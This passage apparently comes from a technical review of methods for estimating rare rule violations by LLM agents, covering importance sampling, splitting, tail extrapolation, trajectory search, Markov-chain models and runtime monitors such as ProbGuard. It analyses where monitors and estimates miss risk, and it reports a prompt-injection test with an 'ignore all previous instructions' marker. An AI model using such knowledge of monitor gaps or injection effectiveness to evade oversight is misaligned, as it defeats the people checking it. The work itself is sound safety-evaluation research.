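Here r is the proposal's own violation probability, so the first part is large when the proposal rarely breaks the rule. The second part depends on how evenly the proposal amplifies the different violations. For each kind of violation, we square its share of the real agent's violations and divide by its share of the proposal's. χ² is the sum of these results minus 1. This shortcut works here because all leaks of one kind have the same weight. For the good proposal, χ² is 0 and the bracket is 9. For the poor one, χ² is about 0.9²/0.000001, or 810,000, and the bracket is about 8 million. Direct sampling has a bracket of 1 million, so the poor proposal is worse than no proposal. Estimating χ²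 from the runs doesn't reveal the problem, because the largest terms come from violations that the proposal almost never produces.

The weights vary more widely in longer runs. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio p/q varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 50 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so weights typically differ by a factor of about two. After 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily produce in one run, the standard deviation is 10 and the typical factor is about 22,000.

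Mean squared relative error, the usual measure of accuracy, can favor estimates that are far too low. With 1,000 runs and a rate of one in a million, direct sampling has an error of about 1,000, while a method that always returns zero has an error of 1. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem on an event with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰, where the squared error showed its largest improvement even though their estimates were scattered and far too low. They therefore report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repetitions, and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

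Their own method, iterative unalignment, makes the proposal by gradually training a copy of the model under test to produce the event more often, while a penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's. The program strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven. Because the copy almost never produces the event at first, training uses a substitute signal that is informative before any violation occurs. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then destroys data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the delete command, a necessary step in the violation. A signal that also covers harmless runs only wastes some samples, but one that misses a way of breaking the rule recreates the problem of the missing link leak.

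The text-only tests covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of one chosen token in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues picked such events because they could estimate the true probability without waiting for the token to appear. The model computes the token's probability at every step, whether or not it draws that token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from any run.

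The table gives the number of runs needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total compute, including training the proposal.

| Event | Probability | Direct runs | Runs with the proposal | Saving in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one rare token, within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
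| the same three in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "and" in any order | 0.66% | 455 | 256 | 0.007 times |

Training each single-token proposal took 38,400 runs, so the method is only worthwhile for rare events. For the common event in the last row, it needed about 146 times as many runs as direct sampling. Across 80 single-token tests with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the median reduction in runs was 5,670-fold. The smaller reductions for three tokens are probably a better guide to agents, whose violations often need several steps that can happen in different orders. The method did somewhat worse on the larger model, but it still needed only about 1,400 runs, compared with 135 million for direct sampling.

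An evaluator can also define a proposal by a score, without training a second model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probability of each text by an exponential function of its score. Suppose a text has a danger score of 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and the function grows tenfold with each point, from 1 to 1,000. The four products are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 3.7. Dividing by this total gives texts with a score of 3 a probability of 1/3.7, or about 27%, under the proposal. Weighting each of these texts by 3.7/1,000 recovers their original probability, since 0.27 × 0.0037 is about 0.001.

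For real texts, there are too many possibilities to list, so the total is unknown and the evaluator can't draw from the proposal directly. Dorman and colleagues instead start with one text, cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change by a rule that favours higher scores. After many rounds, the texts follow the proposal's distribution. The researchers repeat this process with ten strengths of bias in each direction and estimate the unknown totals by comparing the resulting samples.

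Dorman and colleagues tested the method on 100-token outputs from TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. The rare events were stories that are unusually hard or easy to read, and stories that the model gives an unusually high or low probability. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, biased sampling reached outputs orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could. Many of the least readable stories in the biased samples repeat a syllable dozens of times, and the model still gives them a high probability. Doubling the number of changes changed some of the tail estimates by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues regard the tail estimates as probably correct to an order of magnitude.

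The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, which a yes-or-no result such as "leaked or not" doesn't provide. Small changes to a text can also miss an isolated way of producing the event. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their single-token events, it was accurate for the more common ones but found no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the compute of their own method.

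### Copying promising runs

Splitting uses the real agent throughout and spends more effort on runs that have already come partway to a violation. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) describes it as dividing the states into layers around the unsafe ones and estimating the probability of getting from each layer to the next.

Take a safer version of the office agent. It opens the price file in 10% of runs. In 10% of those, it goes on to put a price into a draft for a customer, and it sends 10% of such drafts. The evaluator starts 1,000 runs and saves the 100 or so that open the file, at the moment they do. The next 1,000 runs start from these saved points, and about 100 produce a draft with a price in it. Another 1,000 start from there, and about 100 end in a leak. The estimate is

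0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the stages were independent, the relative standard error would be √(3 × 0.9/100), or 16%. Direct sampling would need about 37,000 complete runs for this precision, compared with 3,000 partial ones. At a rate of one in a million, six such stages would take 6,000 partial runs, and direct sampling would need about 18 million complete runs to match their precision. The real error is larger, because runs copied from the same saved point share a history. If all the drafts in the second stage came from two or three saved runs, the last 1,000 runs would provide little information about the other saved runs.

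The estimate is too low if the agent can leak without passing through the layers in order, for example by attaching the price file without writing any price in the draft. The method also doesn't help when no earlier state is more dangerous than any other, as when the agent leaks only because it picks the wrong "Anna" from the address book. Dengler and colleagues found a related problem in models of equipment failure, where the danger depended on the order in which hidden timers ran out. They solved it by including bounds on the timers in the measure of progress. Their experiments used formal reliability models, not language models.

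Generated text is easy to copy because the model can continue from the text alone. Copying an agent's run also requires restoring the environment exactly as it was at the saved point, including the clock and the conversation with the simulated customer, whereas an ordinary test only resets the environment to its starting condition. A virtual machine snapshot can capture most of this if all the tools run inside the machine, but it can't capture a live website or another company's booking system. Each copy also needs its own environment. If ten copies share one drive and the first deletes a file, the other nine no longer continue from the saved state.

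Liu and colleagues tested a weighted ensemble method that avoids the fixed layers. Each partial run has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, the program groups runs that seem about equally likely to reach the unsafe state, then gives every group about the same number of runs. Suppose 100 runs start with a weight of 0.01 each, and at the first checkpoint 98 look ordinary and 2 have opened the price file. The program keeps 50 ordinary runs, with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 each, and makes 50 copies from the other two, with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 each. If 5 of those copies leak and no other run does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

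The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. In a group with total weight W, the program draws n copies, choosing run i with probability wᵢ/W each time, and gives each copy a weight of W/n. The expected total weight of run i's copies is therefore n × (wᵢ/W) × (W/n) = wᵢ, its original weight. Bad groups can still greatly increase the variance.

The experiments used text only. In the first, TinyStories-33M continued a children's story, and the event was a toxic ending according to a classifier. About a million direct runs gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. This corresponds to about 13 toxic stories, so the reference has a standard error of 28%. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the best version of the method was equivalent to direct sampling with 2.16 times as many runs. It grouped early fragments by the model's internal activations and later ones by the toxicity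 score. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was worse than direct sampling, equivalent to only 0.38 times as many runs, probably because the first few words of a story give little indication of how it will end. Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability itself. Their average over 40 repetitions was within 5% of the reference, but this must be partly luck.

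The second experiment measured how often safety-trained models gave harmful answers to requests from a standard collection. The reference rates reported for Llama-3.1-8B were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough to measure easily by direct sampling.

The method's one clear advantage over a trained proposal is that the evaluator can reuse the runs if the definition of a violation becomes broader. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. The versions that used internal activations stayed within about 2% of the new reference. Estimates from two methods with proposals aimed at the old event were off by about 60%, because those methods had rarely sampled the newly included stories.

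Some problems have no obvious measure of progress towards a violation. For these, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses distances in a learned representation. A neural network turns each input or answer into a list of numbers, and a formula scores how close that list is to those of known failures. The program sets a threshold that about 10% of samples pass, generates new samples above it, and repeats both steps until the samples reach the failure region. The estimate is again a product of probabilities near 0.1.

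On slightly altered images of handwritten digits, the method's average error in estimating the misclassification rate was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of an older splitting method, whose estimate was more than twice the true rate. The true rate was about 0.4%, so the experiment tested the method's accuracy more than its ability to estimate very rare events.

The language-model test used text-only conversations, without tools, in which another model tried to talk Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into giving harmful answers. The attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, and the researchers made the event rare by multiplying these rates by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in a thousand. The estimates differed from the resulting reference by 2.6% on average, but the reference itself was uncertain by about 28% either way. Since an evaluator could measure the 5% to 25% directly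 and do the same multiplication, the test provides little evidence about estimating failures that are rare in themselves.

This version of SCARCE also needs a correction. The program estimates the probability of a region A near the known failures, and the violation probability follows from

P(violation) = P(A) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of cases in A that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that fall in A. Both are estimated from labelled examples. If P(A) is 0.0001, precision is 60% and recall is 75%, the probability of a violation is 0.0001 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.00008. When Wang and colleagues applied a correction measured on one style of attack to a different style, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they measured precision and recall again.

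Under its assumptions, SCARCE guarantees at most a 5% probability that its estimate is ever 20 or more times too high. A safety evaluator needs a limit on how far the estimate can be too low, because underestimating the risk is more dangerous. The guarantee doesn't provide one, since a method that always answered "zero" would also satisfy it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

The methods so far estimate a small probability for one task or prompt. A company that has tested 1,000 tasks may also want to know how bad the worst of its next 100,000 will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, then extrapolate the pattern among the riskiest queries to the larger set.

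Write Q(n) for the risk that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

A theorem about extreme values makes this form plausible for many distributions. Taking logarithms again turns it into a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose, for example, that one task in 100 has a leak probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by two thirds, and the next values are 6.1 and 4.1. The forecast is therefore a leak probability of 0.2% for the worst task in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, even though the agent might never leak during the test.

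In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The queries asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. But the average error of Jones and colleagues' forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

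The extrapolation assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, it can't account for a separate kind of risk that the test missed. Suppose one task in 50,000 contains an unusual file format that makes the office agent leak 40% of the time. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 98% chance of including no such task, in which case its ten riskiest tasks provide no information about this risk.

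These experiments measured text answers to single queries. For most of them, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence in advance and computed the model's probability of producing it, or a keyword in it, in a single pass. This made risks far below one in a million easy to measure. An agent can leak through countless different sequences of calls, so the evaluator would have to estimate each task's small probability with one of the earlier methods and then extrapolate. Dorman and colleagues propose combining these two steps but tested only the first.

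### Enumerating the likely trajectories

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents BOA, a framework that searches the tree of an agent's possible trajectories for those above a likelihood cutoff. BOA reports how much of the combined probability of the trajectories it finds belongs to safe ones, rather than estimating how often the agent breaks a rule. It is the only work in this group tested on agents that use tools.

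A fixed cutoff would exclude every long run, because each extra token lowers a trajectory's probability. The cutoff for n tokens is therefore ε × Lₙ, where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of a run and ε is a small number chosen by the user. Only the model's tokens count, and the framework treats tool results as fixed once the call is known. The safety score is

S = (probability of safe trajectories above the cutoff) / (probability of all trajectories above the cutoff)

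Dividing by the total above the cutoff removes any information about how large that total is. Write m for it. The unsafe trajectories above the cutoff have a probability of m(1 − S), and the remaining 1 − m could be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. So

m(1 − S) ≤ violation probability ≤ 1 − mS

If m is 0.3 and S is 0.99, the violation probability could be between 0.3% and 70.3%. Even if S were a perfect 1, the violation probability could be as high as 70%.

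In practice m can be small, because Lₙ depends mostly on the few most likely sequences. Suppose each of 200 tokens is the model's first choice with probability 0.9 and its second choice with probability 0.1. The average probability of a sequence is (0.9² + 0.1²)²⁰⁰, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. With ε = 0.0001, the cutoff includes only sequences with at most 12 second choices. A run contains 20 second choices on average, and only 3% of runs have 12 or fewer. A complete search above this cutoff would therefore miss the other 97% of runs, including those with the unusual choices that may matter most for safety.

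The search also has to stop before it is complete, and in the experiments it was limited to ten minutes per task. It extends the model's output four tokens at a time and follows the branches that an LLM judge rates most dangerous. Lin and colleagues describe the measured score as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. Because the search favours dangerous branches, this fraction can differ from both S and the agent's actual rate of safe runs.

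They tested four open models on 72 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, chosen to include easy, hard and disputed cases. Qwen2.5 (32B) had the highest average score, 0.53, and Llama-3.1 (70B) had 0.52. On the tasks where all four models had behaved safely in a single run that always took the most likely token, Llama-3.1 (70B) scored 0.88, so the search found unsafe trajectories that the single run had missed. The search took two to six minutes per task on average. In a smaller test with seven prompt-injection cases, removing an obvious "ignore all previous instructions" marker made the attack more effective against all four models.

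An unsafe trajectory found this way is useful even without a complete search. The evaluator knows its probability under the agent's normal settings, apart from any randomness in the tools, and the sum of these probabilities over all the distinct unsafe trajectories found is a lower bound on the violation probability. With long runs this bound may be extremely small, since each exact sequence of tokens is improbable. But the evaluator can still read the trajectory to see what went wrong, and use it as a starting point for splitting or for training a proposal.

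## Computing the probability from a finite model of the agent

An evaluator who can describe an agent by a small Markov chain can solve the chain to get the violation probability from every state at once, instead of counting violations. For the office agent, solving two equations gave a probability of 4% from the "clean" state and 10% from the "holding data" state.

The solution also shows where the risk arises. Write Q for the table of probabilities of moving between the states that are not absorbing, here "clean" and "holding data", and I for the identity matrix. The matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹, known as the fundamental matrix, contains the average number of steps that a run spends in each state before it ends:

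Q = [0.5, 0.2; 0, 0.5]

N = [2, 0.8; 0, 2]

By the first row of N, a run starting in "clean" makes on average 2 calls from "clean" and 0.8 from "holding data". Each call from "holding data" leaks with probability 0.05, so the probability that a run leaks is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A developer could halve this risk by halving either factor.

The chain can come from the known rules of an environment or from recorded trajectories.

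### Solving a known environment

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) take environments whose rules they can write down completely and describe each as a Markov decision process (MDP), a Markov chain in which the probabilities of the next state depend on the action taken. Their program describes the initial state to an LLM in a prompt, reads an action from the answer, and adds to the model every state to which that action can lead. It then does the same for each new state until none are left. Because the LLM has chosen one action in every reachable state, the result is an ordinary Markov chain, which the model checker Storm can solve without sampling error.

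In one test environment, Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five small open models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for an agent trained by trial and error. The fifth, Mistral 7B, fell in with probability 0. Its chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions, which is consistent with a model that answers "up" in every position. Such an agent slides back and forth along the top row forever without falling in or reaching the frisbee.

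The exact probability applies to a very restricted kind of agent. The prompt contains only the current state, so the agent has no memory of earlier steps. Gross and colleagues also fix the random seeds, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. If an ordinary agent would choose a risky action in 10% of its answers to some prompt, the seeded version chooses it always or never. The chain could include the LLM's own action probabilities instead, but the software they used to run the models didn't provide them. The computation can also take a long time, even for small environments. With DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which reasons before it answers, the 17 states of Frozen Lake took more than four hours.

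LLMCHECKER, the method in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), keeps both the sampling and the history. Each state is the whole text so far, and the transitions are the model's token probabilities. The next token then depends only on the current state, so the Markov assumption holds exactly. Because the model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step, the full tree would be enormous. LLMCHECKER therefore follows only the most likely tokens, stopping when their probabilities add up to a threshold α or when it has k of them. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state and ends every branch after L tokens.

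One experiment measured how often models continue "The player won because" with words associated with men. With α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5, the tree for Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check. The computed probability was 0.0365, which is only a lower bound because LLMCHECKER doesn't check the text that the terminal states represent. If each step keeps exactly 80% of the probability, the tree covers 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the total probability, and the true value could be as high as about 0.7. The likelihood cutoff in BOA leaves a similar gap.

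Covering more of the probability requires many more states. In a test with two tokens on Gemma-2B, increasing k from 9 to 32,000 raised the result from 0.004 to 0.005 and the number of states from 499 to 9,637. An agent's tool call can easily take 20 tokens. Mistral's tree grows about twelvefold with each token, so a 20-token tree would have more than 10²¹ states. To model an agent, the evaluator has to merge histories that differ in their text but carry a similar risk.

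### From trajectories to counts

In predicate abstraction, the evaluator chooses some yes-or-no facts, called predicates, and treats two moments as the same state whenever every predicate has the same value in both. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ states.

For the office agent, the predicates could be "has read confidential data", "has leaked" and "has stopped", which have eight combinations. Two of these are impossible, because the agent can't leak data it hasn't read. Two more count as "leaked", whether or not the agent has stopped, and another two count as "finished". The other two combinations are "clean" and "holding data". A run in which the agent searches, opens the price file, drafts a reply and emails the prices becomes

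clean → clean → holding data → holding data → leaked

and adds one to the count of each of these four transitions. To estimate a transition's probability, the evaluator divides its count by the number of steps that left the same state. In the household example from *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei recorded 184 steps from the state in which the stove is off and the robot is in the kitchen. The robot switched the stove on in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

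Suppose 30 runs of the office agent produce these counts:

| From | to clean | to holding data | to leaked | to finished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 30 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 60 |
| holding data | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 24 |

No run leaked, which happens 29% of the time when the true rate is 4%. Dividing the counts by the totals gives a chain with no path to "leaked", so its violation probability is zero.

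Laplace smoothing avoids such zeros by adding a small number, usually 1, to each count. The version in *ProbGuard* adds it only to transitions that the evaluator has declared valid:

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the count of transitions from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total for state i, and kᵢ is the number of valid transitions out of i. From "holding data" the agent can stay, leak or finish, with probabilities 13/27, 1/27 and 13/27, so it eventually leaks with probability 1/14. From "clean" it can stay, open the file or finish, with probabilities 31/63, 13/63 and 19/63, so it eventually opens the file with probability 13/32. The violation probability is 13/32 × 1/14, or 2.9%.

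This estimate happens to be close to the true 4%, but it comes entirely from the one added count between "holding data" and "leaked". If the mail server blocked every leak, the same 30 runs would still give 2.9%. If the evaluator also declared the step from "clean" to "leaked" valid, the same data would give 5.8%.

Smoothing of this kind can also hide a path, because the formula gives a probability of 0 to any transition the evaluator has ruled out as invalid, even if it appears in the recordings. Suppose the search tool displays a preview of the price file, and the agent copies a price from the preview without opening the file. If the first predicate only checks whether the agent opened the file, this run goes straight from "clean" to "leaked". If the evaluator had ruled out that transition, the model would leave out a recorded leak.

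The added counts matter less with more data. After N runs without a leak, the smoothed chain for this agent gives a violation probability of about 1/N. Direct sampling gives a 95% upper limit of 3/N for the same runs, so the smoothed figure cannot replace a confidence interval.

### ProbGuard: using the chain as a monitor

ProbGuard, by Wang, Wei and two co-authors, uses a learned chain to intervene while the agent is running. The first version was published in August 2025 as *Pro2Guard*. Before deployment, ProbGuard learns the chain and computes for every state the probability that the run will stay safe. During a run, it identifies the agent's state, looks up this probability, and intervenes if the probability is below a threshold θ. This lookup keeps the delay below 50 milliseconds per decision for models of up to 32 states, compared with an average of 430 milliseconds for solving the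 chain each time.

The office agent's probability of staying safe is 0.96 in "clean" and 0.90 in "holding data", so with a threshold of θ = 0.95 the monitor intervenes whenever the agent opens the price file. That happens in 40% of runs, and 90% of those runs would not have leaked data.

The main test used GPT-4o-mini as a household agent in a simulator, with tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench. ProbGuard either halted the run or added a warning to the prompt. The warning included the rule, the current state and the predicted risk, so that the agent could revise its plan. The last column below is the unsafe rate divided by the sum of the unsafe and completion rates.

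| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe share of these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 41% |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 37% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 34% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 20% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 20% |
| re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 23% |

Re-prompting reduced the unsafe rate by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks, the best trade-off in the table. The strictest halting reduced the unsafe rate by 94%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten.

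Without monitoring, the two rates add up to 100%, so every run seems to have ended in either a violation or a completed task. With halting at θ = 0.9, they add up to 13%, so most runs ended in neither. Halting runs at random would also lower the unsafe rate but leave the share in the last column at about 41%. At θ = 0.3, the monitor did little better than random halting. At 0.7 and 0.9, it was much better at identifying dangerous runs, though it also stopped most of the safe ones.

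Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, citing the 65% reduction. They add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, and they give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest certainty rating.

The researchers measured false alarms in a different setting, the driving system Apollo, which contains no LLM. On recordings of safe drives, the false-alarm rate was 0% at θ = 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. In seven scenarios that ended in a violation, ProbGuard always raised the alarm beforehand. At θ = 0.3, the alarm came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and less than a second before it in three of the seven scenarios. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where every safe drive also set off the alarm.

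### What the PAC guarantee covers

Wang and Wei prove that, with enough trajectories, their learning procedure is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the safety probability computed from the learned chain is within ε of the value for the true chain with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they calculate that this requires 185 to 1,016 trajectories in the driving scenarios and 530 to about 100,000 in the household tasks. The experiments used 30 per model, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the results above. Wang and Wei present those results as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data.

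The requirement varies so much because small errors in the transition probabilities can have a large effect on the risk when a run stays in one state for a long time. In the office agent's chain, a run that reaches "holding data" makes 2 calls there on average, so an error of 0.001 in the leak probability per call changes the eventual risk by about 0.002. If the agent stayed in that state for 1,000 calls on average, an error of only 0.0001 would change the risk by about 0.1. The bound measures this effect with a conditioning number and multiplies the required sample size by its square. The conditioning number was between 1 and 481 for the household chains and between 10 million and 100 million for driving, where the car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps. Wang and Wei therefore stopped using smoothing for the driving models and accepted a weaker guarantee that covers only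 the property being checked.

Even a chain that met the bound would be too imprecise for most safety claims. With ε = 0.1, if the computed violation probability is 4%, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 14%.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of predicates. The theorem's "true chain" has the same states as the learned one, so the theorem assumes that some chain with those states describes the agent. Suppose the office agent opens the price file for two equally common kinds of task. It never leaks when writing an internal report, but leaks in 20% of runs when replying to a customer. A chain with a single "holding data" state gives both kinds a risk of 10%, and more trajectories only make that estimate more precise. A monitor that intervenes above 15% would never act on the customer replies, although their risk is 20%. The evaluator can add a predicate for the kind of task, but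 only after suspecting that it matters. The same problem arises when the risk depends on events much earlier in the run.

### Testing whether a chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, a method that includes tests of whether a chain fits the data. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, an error code or whether the step is a retry, and groups similar steps into states automatically. Task success and fatal failure are the absorbing states. If s lists the probability of moving directly from each state to success, the probability of success within d steps is the entry for the starting state in

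(I − Qᵈ) × N × s

An evaluator who makes "leaked" an absorbing state and puts the leak probabilities in s gets the office agent's c(d) from the same formula.

TraceToChain smooths by adding 1 to every transition count without excluding invalid transitions, so every state has some chance of moving directly to success or failure. It also gives an interval for each probability, which is useful because some states are rare. In a model of one agent design, the chance that a retry led directly to success was 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%.

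The method accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next step once the current state is known, using the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that penalises a model for extra parameters. The second compares the predicted and observed times to success, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Both tests are needed. On 15 sets of artificial trajectories whose next step depended on the last two states, the timing test accepted every chain, although the first test rejected them all.

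For a safety evaluation, the timing test would have to use the time to a violation. With only three or four violations on record, almost any chain would pass. A test for dependence one step further back probably won't detect that an email at step 400 depends on a file the agent read at step 5.

Pass^k also provides a simple check on whether one chain can describe a whole benchmark. If every run follows the same chain independently, pass^k equals the success rate raised to the power k. A higher pass^k, like GPT-5.2's on Sierra's document-search tasks, means the runs differ in some way the chain leaves out, such as task difficulty.

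The researchers tested TraceToChain on seven sets of trajectories modelled on well-known agent frameworks. A program had generated all the trajectories from absorbing Markov chains, with some noise. The researchers fitted a chain to 200 trajectories from each set and compared its predictions with another 200. The predicted and observed probabilities of success within d steps differed by at most 0.053. This shows that the method can recover a chain where there is one, but not whether real agents behave like such a chain. The paper leaves tests on raw trajectories from τ-bench and SWE-bench to future work. The maximum error, about five percentage points, is also larger than the office agent's leak rate.

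### Models with choices and learned predicates

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP instead of a chain and updates it while the agent works. The model separates the agent's choice of tool from the tool's uncertain result, such as whether a set of software tests passes. After each update, Storm recomputes the probabilities, and the system can alert a person if one crosses a limit. Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs. The model could estimate the chance that a RepairAgent run never writes a fix. The developer has to define the states by hand. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper gives no measurements of its effect on safety.

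The violation probability in an MDP depends on how actions are chosen. A model checker can compute the smallest and largest values over all ways of choosing, written Pmin and Pmax. Suppose an office agent holding the price data can either finish or send another email, and each email leaks the data with probability 0.1. Pmin[F leaked] is 0, because an agent that always finishes never leaks, and Pmax[F leaked] is 1, because an agent that keeps sending emails is certain to leak eventually. Neither value is much help in estimating how often the actual agent leaks.

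*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) computes the largest probability of success and the smallest probability of failure. Both assume the most favourable choices, although the paper describes them as conservative indicators of risk. A cautious evaluator would want the largest probability of failure. Even that would not be a true worst case here, because TriCEGAR uses the raw counts and treats unobserved transitions as impossible.

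TriCEGAR's main contribution is to learn the predicates from recorded runs. It builds a decision tree, choosing at each branch the question that most reduces the uncertainty about the agent's next tool call. For an agent that reads and writes files, one question might be whether it has written any files yet. This saves the work of choosing predicates by hand, but a fact can matter for safety without helping to predict the next tool. If the office agent emails the customer at the same point whether or not it has read the supplier prices, splitting on that fact would not improve the prediction, so the tree would merge the dangerous state with the harmless one.

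TriCEGAR is named after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extended to MDPs. CEGAR starts with a few coarse states and checks the model. If the check finds a violation that the real system couldn't produce, CEGAR splits a state to remove it and checks again. TriCEGAR has no complete description of the real system, so it would treat a violation as suspect when some of its steps appear in no recorded run. This is weaker evidence that the violation is impossible, since a rare violation may be possible but not have happened yet.

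Koohestani and colleagues have not yet implemented this refinement loop. They tested the rest of the method on 1,000 randomly generated sequences of file operations and 1,000 more with anomalies added. The program detected sequences with an unusual length or an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance, probably because some states were too coarse. *ATLAS* (2026) instead has an LLM guide the abstraction before an algorithm learns the model from the agent's trajectories.

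Researchers can get stronger results when they have a formal model of the environment. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, build an abstraction that contains everything a neural network's policy could do, and possibly more. If the abstraction is safe, so is the policy. An abstraction learned from trajectories contains only what the agent happened to do, so showing that it is safe doesn't prove that the agent is.

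### How many runs a chain saves

Learning a chain doesn't by itself make the estimate of the overall violation rate more precise. Suppose 100 runs of the office agent include 40 that open the price file, of which 4 leak. A chain learned from these runs without smoothing gives a probability of 40/100 for opening the file and 4/40 for then leaking. Multiplying them gives 4/100, which is the share of runs that leaked.

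This is true for any choice of states, provided that every run has ended and there is no horizon. The average number of visits to each state is the same in the learned chain as in the recordings, so multiplying the visits by the recorded leak probabilities gives the recorded number of leaks per run. A poor abstraction distorts the risk from intermediate states and the risk within a horizon, but the overall rate is still the same as the one found by counting leaks in the recordings.

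For a PAC bound with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 runs for direct sampling. This is also the smallest number that Wang and Wei give for a learned chain, but direct sampling does not need the Markov assumption.

A chain saves runs when the evaluator can add information that ordinary runs don't contain. The checker for memoryless agents needs no sampling at all, because it uses the rules of the environment instead. The evaluator can also start runs in a dangerous state. Suppose a safer office agent opens the price file in 1% of runs and leaks in 1% of those, for an overall rate of one in 10,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no leak. The evaluator could instead use 500 ordinary runs to estimate how often the agent opens the file, and 500 runs that begin with the file open to estimate how often it then leaks. The first half would contain about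 five file openings and the second about five leaks, so the product of the two estimated rates would have a relative standard error of about 63%. That is a rough estimate, but direct sampling would need about 25,000 runs to match it.

Splitting makes a similar saving by copying real runs when the agent opens the file. Starting from a prepared state is easier because the evaluator doesn't have to save and restore whole environments. But this shortcut assumes that an agent that finds the file already open behaves like one that searched for it, and the evaluator can test this only by comparing the two kinds of run.

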